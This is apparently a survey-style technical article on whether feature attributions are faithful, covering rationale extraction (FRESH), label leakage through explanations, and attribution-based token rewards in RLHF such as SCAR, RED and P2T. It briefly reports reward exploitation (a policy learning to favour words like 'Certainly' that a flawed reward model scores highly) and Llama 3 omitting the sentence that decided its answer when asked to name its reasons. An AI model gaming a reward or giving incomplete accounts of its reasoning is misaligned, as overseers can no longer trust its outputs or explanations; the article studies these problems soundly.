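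In an earlier system, Lei and colleagues (2016) trained the selector and the classifier together. Selecting a word is a yes-or-no step without a usable gradient, so they used reinforcement learning, which gave unstable results and needed a lot of tuning. Training the models one after another avoids these problems.

### Accuracy on a fraction of the text

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five English datasets. The table shows macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and then averages the results across classes. A perfect score is 1. The last two columns give the best variant of each system.

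| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences from film reviews | 17 | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 30 | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 349 | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Full film reviews | 728 | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Passages with questions | 297 | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

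FRESH scores almost as well as a classifier given the full text on long film reviews and passages. On single sentences, where a fifth of the text is three or four words, it falls short of a perfect score by nearly twice as much as the full-text classifier. The FRESH scores are also slightly inflated, because each is the best of four variants on the test data.

The table has no row for randomly selected words, so it doesn't show how much the attributions contributed. A study with human readers suggests that they may have contributed less than the scores imply. Three people classified each of 100 film reviews from an extract, and the majority answer was right for 92% of reviews when FRESH chose the consecutive words and 84% when a run of the same length was chosen at random. For the passages with questions, the majority was right 69% and 65% of the time. A classifier may differ from human readers,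 but almost any 200 consecutive words of a film review probably reveal whether the critic liked the film.

### What the construction guarantees

The guarantee holds for the final classifier, which cannot have used words it never received. It doesn't show that the support model relied on the highlighted words, and Jain and colleagues say that the scores need not be faithful to that model. In the planted-cue experiment on beer reviews, a classifier relied on "the" and "a", but its attention was spread almost evenly over the text. Suppose FRESH used such a model as its support model, and its attention happened to favour "delicious". The final classifier would then learn from "delicious", and the explanation of its predictions would be correct, but a label that recorded "delicious" as the support model's reason would be false.

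Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that FRESH cannot explain why it selected a rationale or how the final classifier uses it. The classifier may rely on only one word in a 200-word rationale.

The support model reads the whole text, so changing an unselected word can change the scores of all the others, and therefore which words are selected. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems of this type as guaranteeing that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction, but this is true only while the selection stays fixed. In the nine-word review, replacing "acting" with "popcorn" might lower the score of "wonderful" so far that the second rule selects "plot drags". The prediction would then change from positive to negative, although the final classifier never received "acting" or "popcorn".

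*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still makes the stronger claim that the design guarantees the selected features are the ones used for the prediction. It also trains small models to copy a larger model's rationales, so the larger model's unexplained choices become part of the training signal.

### When the selection reveals the label

Suppose every review in a dataset contains both "the" and "a". An explainer with access to the predicted class marks "the" when the prediction is positive and "a" when it is negative. A second classifier trained on the marked words will recover every predicted label, although neither word reveals anything about sentiment. This is label leakage, but unlike in the planted-cue experiment, the reviews are unaltered and the information comes only from the choice of which word to mark.

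Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an exact definition. Let $v$ be a set of word positions, $x_v = a$ the event that the words at those positions are $a$, and $E_v = 1$ the event that the explainer selects exactly those positions. The explanation encodes the label $y$ if, for some explanations that actually occur,

$$P(y \mid x_v = a,\; E_v = 1) \neq P(y \mid x_v = a)$$

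The right side measures how well the words predict the label wherever they appear, while the left side also takes into account that the explainer selected them. If half the reviews are positive and the predictions are always correct, the probability that a review is positive is 0.5 given that it contains "the", but 1 given that the explainer selected "the".

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case with handwritten digits. The method tested, L2X, trains a selector, which chooses pixels, together with a classifier, which predicts the digit from them. With only one of the 784 pixels in each image, the classifier was 96.0% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a classifier that received the whole image. The selector had encoded the digit in the position of the pixel. The researchers then gave the same pixels to a classifier trained on randomly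 masked images, a test called EVAL-X. Random masks are unrelated to the label, so this classifier could not learn the code, and its accuracy was 11.4%, close to chance for ten digits. Tests that remove features and retrain the network, such as ROAR, can miss the problem because the new network learns the code.

FRESH is less exposed to this problem because its training doesn't reward the support model for choosing words that work as a code. But its final classifier learns from the selections, so it can still pick up any code that arises by accident. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) looked for such codes by giving a small network only the positions of the selected words, not the words themselves. The table shows how often that network correctly predicted the system's decision.

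| Dataset | Chance | Positions from FRESH | Positions from Lei and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 50.0% | 52.2% | 59.7% |
| News topics | 25.0% | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Long film reviews | 50.0% | 54.2% | 69.1% |
| Medical trials | 33.3% | 38.9% | 33.5% |
| Reviews of electronics | 50.0% | 58.4% | 60.8% |

In every dataset, the positions of the words FRESH extracts predict the decision better than chance, though usually less well than the positions from the jointly trained system. Some of this advantage over chance may have other causes, because the chance figures assume that all decisions are equally common and the positions also reveal the length of the text. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that the result doesn't prove that the final classifier uses this information. On the single sentences and the news stories, the positions alone predict the decision far less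 well than the extracted words do. The test would not detect a code that signals the decision through which words are selected, such as "the" or "a".

### Relevant words can leak too

Leakage is harder to notice when the selected features look sensible. Puli and colleagues construct a case with three coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each 0 or 1. If $c$ is 1, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c$ is 0, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. An explainer that may select only one feature selects $a$ when $c$ is 1 and $b$ when $c$ is 0. A second classifier can copy the selected value and be right 90% of the time. But $a$ on its own matches the label in only 70% of cases:

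$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

The other 20 percentage points come from $c$, which the explainer used but did not select. Someone who saw only the selected features would have no reason to suspect that $c$ mattered.

Jethani and colleagues (2021) give a medical example. In patients with chest pain, a blood test for troponin indicates whether the heart is injured. If the troponin result is abnormal, a heart scan is informative. If the result is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An explanation that shows only the scan or the X-ray omits the test that made it relevant. *Hide&Seek* (2026) calls inputs like the troponin test switch features and studies them without the earlier paper's restrictions on the number of classes or on how the label depends on the features.

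Language models can produce the same pattern. Puli and colleagues gave short reviews to Llama 3, each with one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. They prompted the model to classify the writer's opinion of the film and to select all the words it had based its answer on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Developers sometimes train smaller models on such explanations, and Puli and colleagues warn that these models may learn to ignore the omitted words.

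Puli and colleagues propose a score called STRIPE-X, which starts from EVAL-X and subtracts a penalty for any information about the label that the selection reveals beyond the selected values. They used it to test REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues designed in 2021 to prevent selections that encode the label. In an image task where a colour determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label, REAL-X selected the right picture and omitted the colour throughout the dataset. Puli and colleagues had allowed it only one patch, but a complete explanation needed two. A strict length limit can therefore cause leakage even in a method built to avoid it. STRIPE-X depends on estimated probabilities and on the weight of the penalty, which Puli and colleagues set to a value that ranked their known examples correctly.

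### Explanations computed for one class

Ordinary attribution methods can leak a label without using anything like a code. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM explain one class at a time and give low scores to features that count against it. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) gives the example of a hospital note containing the words "denies chest pain". The probability that the patient will return to hospital within a month might be 55% based on the whole note, but might appear to be 80% if the explanation omits "denies".

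The harm depends on which class the method explains. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the method explains the true label, the selected features can predict that label better than the complete input does. A developer who extracts rationales from an annotated training set could easily make this mistake, because the annotated class seems the natural one to explain. The second classifier would then learn from extracts that nobody can produce for new texts, because their labels are unknown. Explaining the predicted class avoids this problem, since the prediction contains no information beyond the input, but can still make that class look more certain than it is.

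Their remedy is to compare the probabilities of all classes before and after the deletion. They give a subset $S$ of the features the value

$$v(S) = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x_S)\bigr)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For the hospital note, an extract that gives 80% has a divergence of 0.159 from the original 55%. A second extract that gives 50% has a divergence of only 0.005. A method that tries to maximise the probability of a return to hospital prefers the first extract, while a distribution-aware method prefers the second. SHAP-KL, one of the methods they propose, computes Shapley values for $v$.

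The researchers compared three distribution-aware methods with seven that explain one class, using heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. In all three datasets, when the seven methods explained the true label, many of them selected features that appeared to predict it better than was possible from the whole input. The features selected by SHAP-KL and a faster version of it mostly did not.

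When the seven methods explained the predicted class instead, the advantage was much less clear. The table shows the best method of each kind. The score is the average log-likelihood of the true label as the highest-ranked features are added, so values closer to zero are better.

| Data | Best distribution-aware method | Best method for the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Heart recordings | −0.068 (REAL-X) | −0.069 (Grad-CAM) |
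| Retina photographs | −1.400 (FastSHAP-KL) | −1.443 (Integrated Gradients) |
| Discharge notes | −0.618 (SHAP-KL) | −0.614 (LIME and SHAP-S) |

Only the difference on the retina photographs exceeds the statistical uncertainty, and REAL-X was second worst of the ten methods on them. For text, these results give no reason to prefer a distribution-aware method once the developer has stopped explaining the true label. Jethani and colleagues prove that the best possible method for their score is distribution-aware, but none of the methods they tested optimises that score directly.

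### Selecting before or after the decision

Jacovi and Goldberg object to the approach of selecting text first and predicting afterwards, because the selector may already have predicted a label and may pass on whatever words will lead the classifier to the same one. This would mislead people, who naturally read a highlight as a summary from which the system then reached its decision. In FRESH, the support model is itself a classifier, so the actual order is to predict, select and predict again.

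In one hypothetical example, a film review mentions Iran and says the critic was disappointed by the film's short length. A selector trained to imitate human rationales might classify the review as negative because of "Iran", but highlight "disappointed" because people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. The second classifier does receive only the highlighted word. But a developer checking for prejudice would find nothing wrong, even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the prediction.

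Jacovi and Goldberg propose a method in which a model first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for words that support the decision, and the same model reads only those words to check that it still predicts the same class. The model's training includes randomly masked texts so that it can handle fragments. The method doesn't reduce accuracy because the final decision doesn't depend on the selected words. The check is a yes-or-no version of sufficiency, so it doesn't test whether the original prediction depended on those words.

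The check is too weak to support their claim that this order makes hidden codes impossible. A classifier with two classes has to return one of them even for the single word "the". If it returns "positive", then "the" passes as evidence for every positive review. The hospital note without "denies" also passes, since 55% and 80% both lead to the same prediction. Requiring the probability to stay close to its original value would catch the hospital note, and would also catch "the" whenever the original prediction was confident.

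### What the second classifier's accuracy can establish

If the second classifier is accurate on new texts, the extracts contain information about the label, which may come from the words themselves or from the fact that the explainer selected them. Accuracy on the training texts is even weaker evidence. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on a random tenth of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that selection can create false correlations, but the high accuracy did not carry over to the validation data, so the classifier may just have memorised its training examples.

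The second classifier can also be more accurate with the less faithful of two attributions. Suppose a support model classifies hotel reviews by the hotel's name, because most hotels in the training data had consistently good or bad reviews. A faithful attribution selects the names, and a classifier trained on them fails on reviews of new hotels. An unfaithful attribution that selects words such as "filthy" and "charming" produces a much better classifier. The second classifier's accuracy depends on how informative the selected words are about the label, whether or not the support model used them.

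Replacing the second classifier with one trained on random masks does not remove this problem. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia and colleagues built explanations from words that are statistically typical of the predicted label, using no other information from the model. On film reviews, ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, too high for the test to flag them as a code. That result is reasonable because the words do predict the label, but they don't show how the model reached its prediction.

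A few comparisons can help narrow down the source of the second classifier's accuracy. Testing random extracts of the same length shows how much accuracy any selection would give. A classifier that receives only the positions of the selected words shows how much those positions reveal. The accuracy gap between the second classifier and one trained on random masks gives a rough estimate of the total leakage, though the classifier trained on random masks may also do worse because it has to handle every possible extract. The developer still needs a deletion test on the support model to find out whether it relied on the selected words.

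*Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports* (2026) also relies on comparing accuracies. It uses an ensemble of teacher models, instead of attributions, to label sentences that support particular findings. A smaller model learns to extract these sentences, and a separate classifier predicts the outcome from them. The paper compares this classifier with one that reads the full report, in order to isolate the information in the extracts. The extractor has less opportunity to leak the outcome because it is trained to find evidence for specific findings, not for the outcome. But the number of extracted sentences could still help predict the outcome, even if their content did not. In another version, the classifier reads both the extract and the report, so it could use anything in the report.

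Leakage does not always harm a system that keeps using the same explainer. If the explainer highlights "the" when the first model predicts a positive review and "a" when it predicts a negative one, the second classifier will be as accurate on new reviews as the first model. Leakage does harm when someone uses the extracts without the explainer. Liu and colleagues mention that some researchers treat extracted text as a cleaned dataset for training other models. A model trained on these extracts would learn nothing it could apply to an ordinary review, which contains both words.

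## Reward-model attributions used as rewards for single tokens

FRESH uses attribution scores only to decide which words to keep, but some methods for training language models use the scores themselves as rewards. A reward model scores a finished answer or one step of a solution, and an attribution divides that score among the tokens. If the attribution is wrong, training encourages or discourages the wrong tokens.

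### One score for a whole answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. A language model then writes new answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

An ordinary reward model scores only the complete answer. If a 200-token answer scores 0.8, we can't tell from the score whether the fifth token helped. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common training algorithm, deals with this by training a second network to predict the final score from unfinished text. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), often used for mathematics, compares several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same credit, so it discourages correct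 reasoning in a failed answer as much as the mistake. A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, but a step can still contain hundreds of tokens.

### Dividing the score by attention

Attention Based Credit, the method that Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes the division from the reward model's own attention weights. The reward model computes its score at the last token, so they use the weights from that position in the last layer and rescale them to sum to 1 over the answer. If $R$ is the score of an answer with $T$ tokens and $a_t$ is the weight of token $t$, the token's reward is

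$$r_t = \beta\, a_t R + (1-\beta)\,[t=T]\,R$$

where $[t=T]$ is 1 for the last token and 0 for the others. At $\beta = 1$ the weights divide the whole score, and at $\beta = 0$ it all goes to the last token, as in ordinary RLHF. For example, a score of 4 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give rewards of 2, 1.2 and 0.8.

The method needs almost no extra computation because the reward model already calculates the weights. But a token with a large weight does not necessarily have a large effect on the answer's score. Also, no weight is negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as that score. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats the good and bad parts of an answer alike.

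### Dividing the score by Shapley values

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use Shapley values, which can be negative. They divide the answer into units, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. To find the value of a set of units, they put blanks in place of all the others and run the reward model. Each unit's Shapley value $\phi_i$ becomes a reward at the unit's last token:

$$r_t = \alpha\,\phi_{i}\,[t = t_i] + (1-\alpha)\,[t=T]\,R$$

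Here $t_i$ is the position where unit $i$ ends, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the score the method distributes.

In the SCAR example, a language model continues a film review that begins "While some scenes were". SCAR gives "moving" a reward of +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, but "disturbing" gets −0.5 and "sit", from "sit through", gets −1.8. A person would probably give "disturbing" a lower score than "sit". The scores may still be faithful if the reward model reacts strongly to "sit through", but the example alone doesn't show whether it does.

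Shapley values take a lot of computation, so Cao and colleagues use an approximation that groups neighbouring units into blocks. For short summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 hours on one GPU with single tokens as units and 7 hours with phrases. The reward model must also score text full of blanks, which it has probably rarely seen in training. A program that only checks the final answer to a mathematics problem cannot score such text.

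The table compares the average rewards in the two papers. "Even split" gives every token the same share and so contains no attribution.

| Task | Chan: score at end | Chan: even split | Chan: attention | Cao: score at end | Cao: even split | Cao: SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
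| Helpful dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Each attribution method came first in its own paper. In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, however, the even split achieved six sevenths of the improvement while using no information about the tokens. The even split also helped with dialogue and hurt with film reviews in Chan and colleagues' paper, but did the opposite in Cao and colleagues' paper, even though the latter used Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks. Part of the difference may come from how the papers measure reward, since Chan and colleagues average it during training and Cao and colleagues report it on test prompts afterwards. Such reversals make it risky to credit a gain of a few tenths to the attribution.

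Judgements by other language models agree with the reward scores. One judge preferred Attention Based Credit's dialogue answers to those from ordinary RLHF in 69% of comparisons. SCAR's summaries won 61% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and 60% of those with Attention Based Credit.

### When a wrong division does no lasting harm

Both papers claim that their rewards leave the best policy unchanged. A policy is a rule for choosing the next action, and here the policy is the language model. The claim relies on Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 theorem on potential-based reward shaping.

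A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state $s_t$, which here consists of the prompt and the tokens written so far. The developer adds the change in potential to each token's reward:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards and is 1 in this setting. If every finished answer has a potential of 0, the additions still to come from any point in an answer sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, because the intermediate potentials cancel. This sum is the same whichever token comes next, so the additions don't change which token is best.

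For example, suppose the language model has written "Simply" and can finish with "superb", for a total score of 1.0, or with "fine", for 0.8. The table shows two ways to divide these scores. The first uses an unrealistically high potential of 5 for the text "Simply". The second uses attention, assuming that "Simply" gets 90% of it when "superb" follows but 20% when "fine" does.

| Finished text | Score | Potential: reward for "Simply" | Potential: reward for second word | Attention: reward for "Simply" | Attention: reward for second word |
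|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simply superb | 1.0 | 5 | −4.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Simply fine | 0.8 | 5 | −4.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

With the potential, "superb" keeps its advantage of 0.2 over "fine". Training may take longer because PPO's value network first has to learn to predict these unusual rewards, but PPO still learns to prefer the better word. With attention, each text's rewards still add up to the correct total, but "fine" gets a larger reward than "superb". PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, so it would learn to write the worse text.

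The theorem doesn't cover the attention rewards because they depend on later tokens. The potential in Chan and colleagues' proof multiplies the finished answer's score by the attention on the tokens written so far. Both numbers depend on the complete answer, but the proof treats the score as constant even though the next token can change it.

SCAR has the same problem. Cao and colleagues prove only that the Shapley values add up to the answer's score, so each finished answer keeps the same total reward. The policy with the highest expected total therefore stays the same, and an algorithm that credited every token with the full total would be unaffected by how that total is divided. But the experiments used PPO, which doesn't credit every token with the full total, and the Shapley value of an early phrase can change with the text that follows it.

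One method does meet the theorem's conditions. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, reward each token by the change in the reward model's score when that token is added:

$$r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

The potential is the reward model's score for the prompt $x$ and the unfinished answer $y_{\le t}$, which ends at token $t$. Later words cannot affect this score. The reward model may score unfinished text badly because it was trained on complete answers, but those errors cancel. Scoring the answer this way roughly follows one of the orders that a Shapley value averages over, the order in which the language model wrote the tokens.

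Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, extend the claim to all additive attributions, including LIME and SHAP. These attributions also depend on the finished answer, so the same objection applies. Koo and colleagues also use the softmax function to convert the attribution scores into positive shares of the reward. If the answer's score is positive, a token that lowered it still receives a small reward. If the score is negative, the token that helped most receives the largest penalty.

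### P2T and the effect of replacing a token

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the score of a single step among its tokens. Its method, P2T (process-to-token), defines a token's influence as the fall in the step's reward when a null token replaces it. The null token is padding, which language models normally use to fill unused space.

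Exact influences would require one run of the reward model for every token. Wu and colleagues instead estimate them all from a single gradient calculation:

$$I_i \approx g_i \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

The vectors $e_i$ and $e_\varnothing$ represent the token and the null token inside the reward model, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the step's reward with respect to $e_i$. The attribution is gradient times input with the null token as baseline, so it too can miss a token that mattered if the reward has levelled off.

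P2T then discards the sign of each influence and turns its size into a share of the step's reward $R_s$:

$$r_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}$$

The strength $\eta$ is 0.5 by default. Wu and colleagues also tested a signed version, which adds to the reward when the influence is positive and subtracts from it when the influence is negative. The table shows both versions for a three-token step, first treated as correct with a reward of 1 and then as wrong with a reward of −1.

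| Influence | Correct step, P2T | Correct step, signed | Wrong step, P2T | Wrong step, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 1.30 | 1.30 | −1.30 | −0.70 |
| −0.3 | 1.15 | 0.85 | −1.15 | −1.15 |
| +0.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | −1.05 | −0.95 |

In the correct step, the token that lowered the score receives 1.15, more than the 1.05 for the token that raised it slightly. In the wrong step, the first token gets the heaviest penalty, although the step would have scored lower without it. The rule gives the heaviest penalties to the tokens with the largest effect in either direction, although Wu and colleagues describe it as penalising the "culprit" tokens most.

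Turning influences into shares also discards their absolute size. Influences of 0.006, −0.003 and 0.001 would produce the same rewards as the influences in the table. In a step where no token matters much, small errors in the gradient estimate can therefore determine which tokens get the extra reward.

### Results and the signed version

Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. Its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 48.0% when the reward depended only on the final answer, and 53.8% when P2T was added. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 40.3%, equivalent to solving three or four more problems. P2T also improved every other model they tested, on every benchmark.

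Part of this gain comes from P2T's process reward model rather than from the attribution. Giving every token the undivided reward of its step raised the average from 48.0% to 50.6%. Dividing the reward among tokens added the remaining 3.2 percentage points.

That is a surprisingly large effect for a small change. In a correct step of 300 tokens, the extra reward averages 0.5/300, or less than 0.002, on top of a reward of 1. A few tokens may receive most of it. The extra reward can also matter more than its size suggests because P2T adds the token reward to GRPO's credit for the whole answer:

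$$A_i = \hat A + \alpha\, r_i$$

Here $\hat A$ is GRPO's credit and $\alpha$ is 1 by default. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong, so a wrong answer gets a credit of −1. In a correct step of such an answer, the −1 cancels the step's reward of 1 and leaves only the extra rewards, which are 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for the three tokens above. The attribution alone then determines which tokens the training encourages most.

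Accuracy varied with the choice of null token, which is some evidence that the content of the attribution matters. Average accuracy was 53.8% with the padding token, 52.5% with the average of all token vectors and 51.4% with a vector of zeros, compared with 50.6% without any division. With the marker that ends a turn in a conversation, it was 50.3%, so the benefit of the attribution disappeared. Wu and colleagues suggest that this marker affects the reward model's judgement because it signals a complete answer.

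The signed version reached 52.6%, which is better than no division but worse than P2T's 53.8%. If the estimated signs are right, P2T's rewards are less faithful than the signed version's, because P2T gives extra reward to tokens that lowered the score. Higher accuracy after training is therefore not a measure of faithfulness.

The result doesn't prove that the signs are wrong either. The gradient may estimate importance better than direction, as SHAP did for GPT-2's internal features. But correct signs could also make poor rewards. For example, a word such as "wait" might lower a step's score but lead the language model to correct a mistake.

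Wu and colleagues offer another explanation, that positive and negative terms are usually unbalanced within a step. In the correct step above, P2T adds 0.5 in extra rewards and the signed version adds only 0.2, so the two versions differ in total reward as well as in signs. They report no repeated training runs, so a difference of 1.2 points could partly be chance. They leave better use of the signs to future work.

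### Limits on the damage from attribution errors

Unlike Attention Based Credit and SCAR, P2T does not claim to preserve the best policy. It adds rewards instead of dividing a fixed total, so a systematic error could change the training objective. Wu and colleagues rely on practical limits instead.

Every token keeps the step's reward as a baseline because the gradient estimates may be noisy. At the default strength, a token in a correct step with a reward of 1 receives between 1 and 1.5, so an attribution error cannot turn its reward into a penalty. Varying the strength $\eta$ between 0.25 and 1 changed average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, which suggests that its exact value matters little.

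If the process reward model is unreliable, Wu and colleagues recommend a smaller $\alpha$, or one that starts small and grows during training. They also advise first checking the reward model's judgements on the training problems. These precautions address a different fault from the one the baseline addresses. If the reward model approves a wrong step, the baseline is wrong, and every token in the step gets a reward it should not have. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces these mistaken rewards and the useful ones by the same factor.

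### Training gains as evidence of faithfulness

Token rewards can improve training even when they are unfaithful, much as second classifiers trained on highlighted text can do well with unfaithful highlights. Li and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusting the last one to keep the total unchanged. Even when the noise varied as much as the rewards, training worked better than with a single reward at the end. A developer could therefore see a clear gain even if the division of reward among tokens was badly distorted. However, the noise was random, so the result doesn't extend to systematic errors, such as those of an attribution method that always favours punctuation.

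When attribution-based rewards fail, the cause is also hard to identify. In Li and colleagues' question-answering experiment with a LLaMA model, the average reward was 1.46 with ordinary PPO, −0.43 with Attention Based Credit and 3.48 with RED. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights do not capture the tokens' true contributions, but they did not measure those contributions. The attention rewards also depend on later words, which could have caused the failure even if the attributions were faithful.

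The ranking of attribution methods can depend on the measure too. Koo and colleagues compared attention, SHAP and LIME on helpful dialogue. Attention had the highest average reward, at 6.24, followed by SHAP at 5.91 and LIME at 5.86. But attention had the lowest win rate when a language model judged the answers against those of the original model, at 51.4%, compared with 54.0% for SHAP and 54.4% for LIME. Neither measure shows whether an attribution matches what the reward model used.

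### Faithful to a reward model that may be wrong

Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to answers that begin with "Certainly". A faithful attribution will give that word a large reward, and the language model will learn to use it more. Chan and colleagues warn that more efficient training may increase this kind of exploitation, although they saw no sign of it in their experiments.

Reward models are far from perfect even on whole answers. Cao and colleagues' model for summaries agreed with human preferences in about 74% of validation pairs. In Li and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the reward model scored RED's answers higher than the original LLaMA model's in 98% of comparisons, whereas GPT-4 rated them better in 60% and tied in 20%. GPT-4 can also be wrong, but the gap suggests that part of the improvement existed only in the reward model's scores.

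For P2T, the choice of process reward model mattered more than the choice between signed and unsigned rewards. Average accuracy with three different reward models was 53.8%, 52.4% and 50.0%. This comparison doesn't test whether any of the reward models identifies the right tokens.

Even when the reward model is sound and the attribution is faithful, the attribution may not measure how much a token contributed to the final result. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) points out that process reward models evaluate whether a step is correct, not whether it caused the final result. A correct calculation may be irrelevant to the solution. Conversely, the word "substitute" at the start of a step may commit the language model to the approach that works, but replacing that word in the finished text may barely change the step's score because the equations that follow make the approach obvious. If the language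 model had generated a different word there, it might have written different equations.

### Direct tests

None of the papers on Attention Based Credit, SCAR and P2T compares its attributions with an independent measurement of each token's effect on the reward model. For P2T, a developer could do this simply by taking a few hundred steps, replacing their tokens with the null token one at a time, and checking how well the gradient estimates match the actual changes in reward in size and sign.

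Evidence from other settings suggests that attributions may be a poor match for tokens' actual effects. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) warns that gradient-based attribution can be an unreliable approximation of causal effects. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with the measured effects of editing tokens in the reasoning of two language models. The correlation was lower when the comparison covered every token in a small sample of responses. The researchers suspect that noise dominates because most tokens have very low scores. This may matter for P2T because it also gives every token a share of the reward, including the many with little influence, although P2T uses a different estimator and the models studied were not reward models.

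A second control would shuffle P2T's shares among the tokens of each step and repeat the training. This would keep the amount and unevenness of the extra rewards but break the link between each token's reward and its attribution. If accuracy stayed near 53.8%, the gain would not depend on finding the right tokens. If it fell to about 50.6%, the attributions would contain useful information, though this could still be about importance and not direction.

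To test whether a token caused the final result, a developer has to return to the point before the token, try another one, let the language model continue, and compare the results over many attempts, rather than just change the finished text. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit, treats process reward models as only proxies unless they have been calibrated against such tests.

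Even these tests have some error. Developers usually return to an earlier point by feeding the text up to that point back into the language model. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) explains that this does not restore exactly the same internal state, because the order of rounding operations differs. The probabilities of the next tokens can therefore change slightly. Zhang recommends repeating continuations without changing any token to measure how much the results vary. A difference smaller than that variation is not evidence that a token had any effect.
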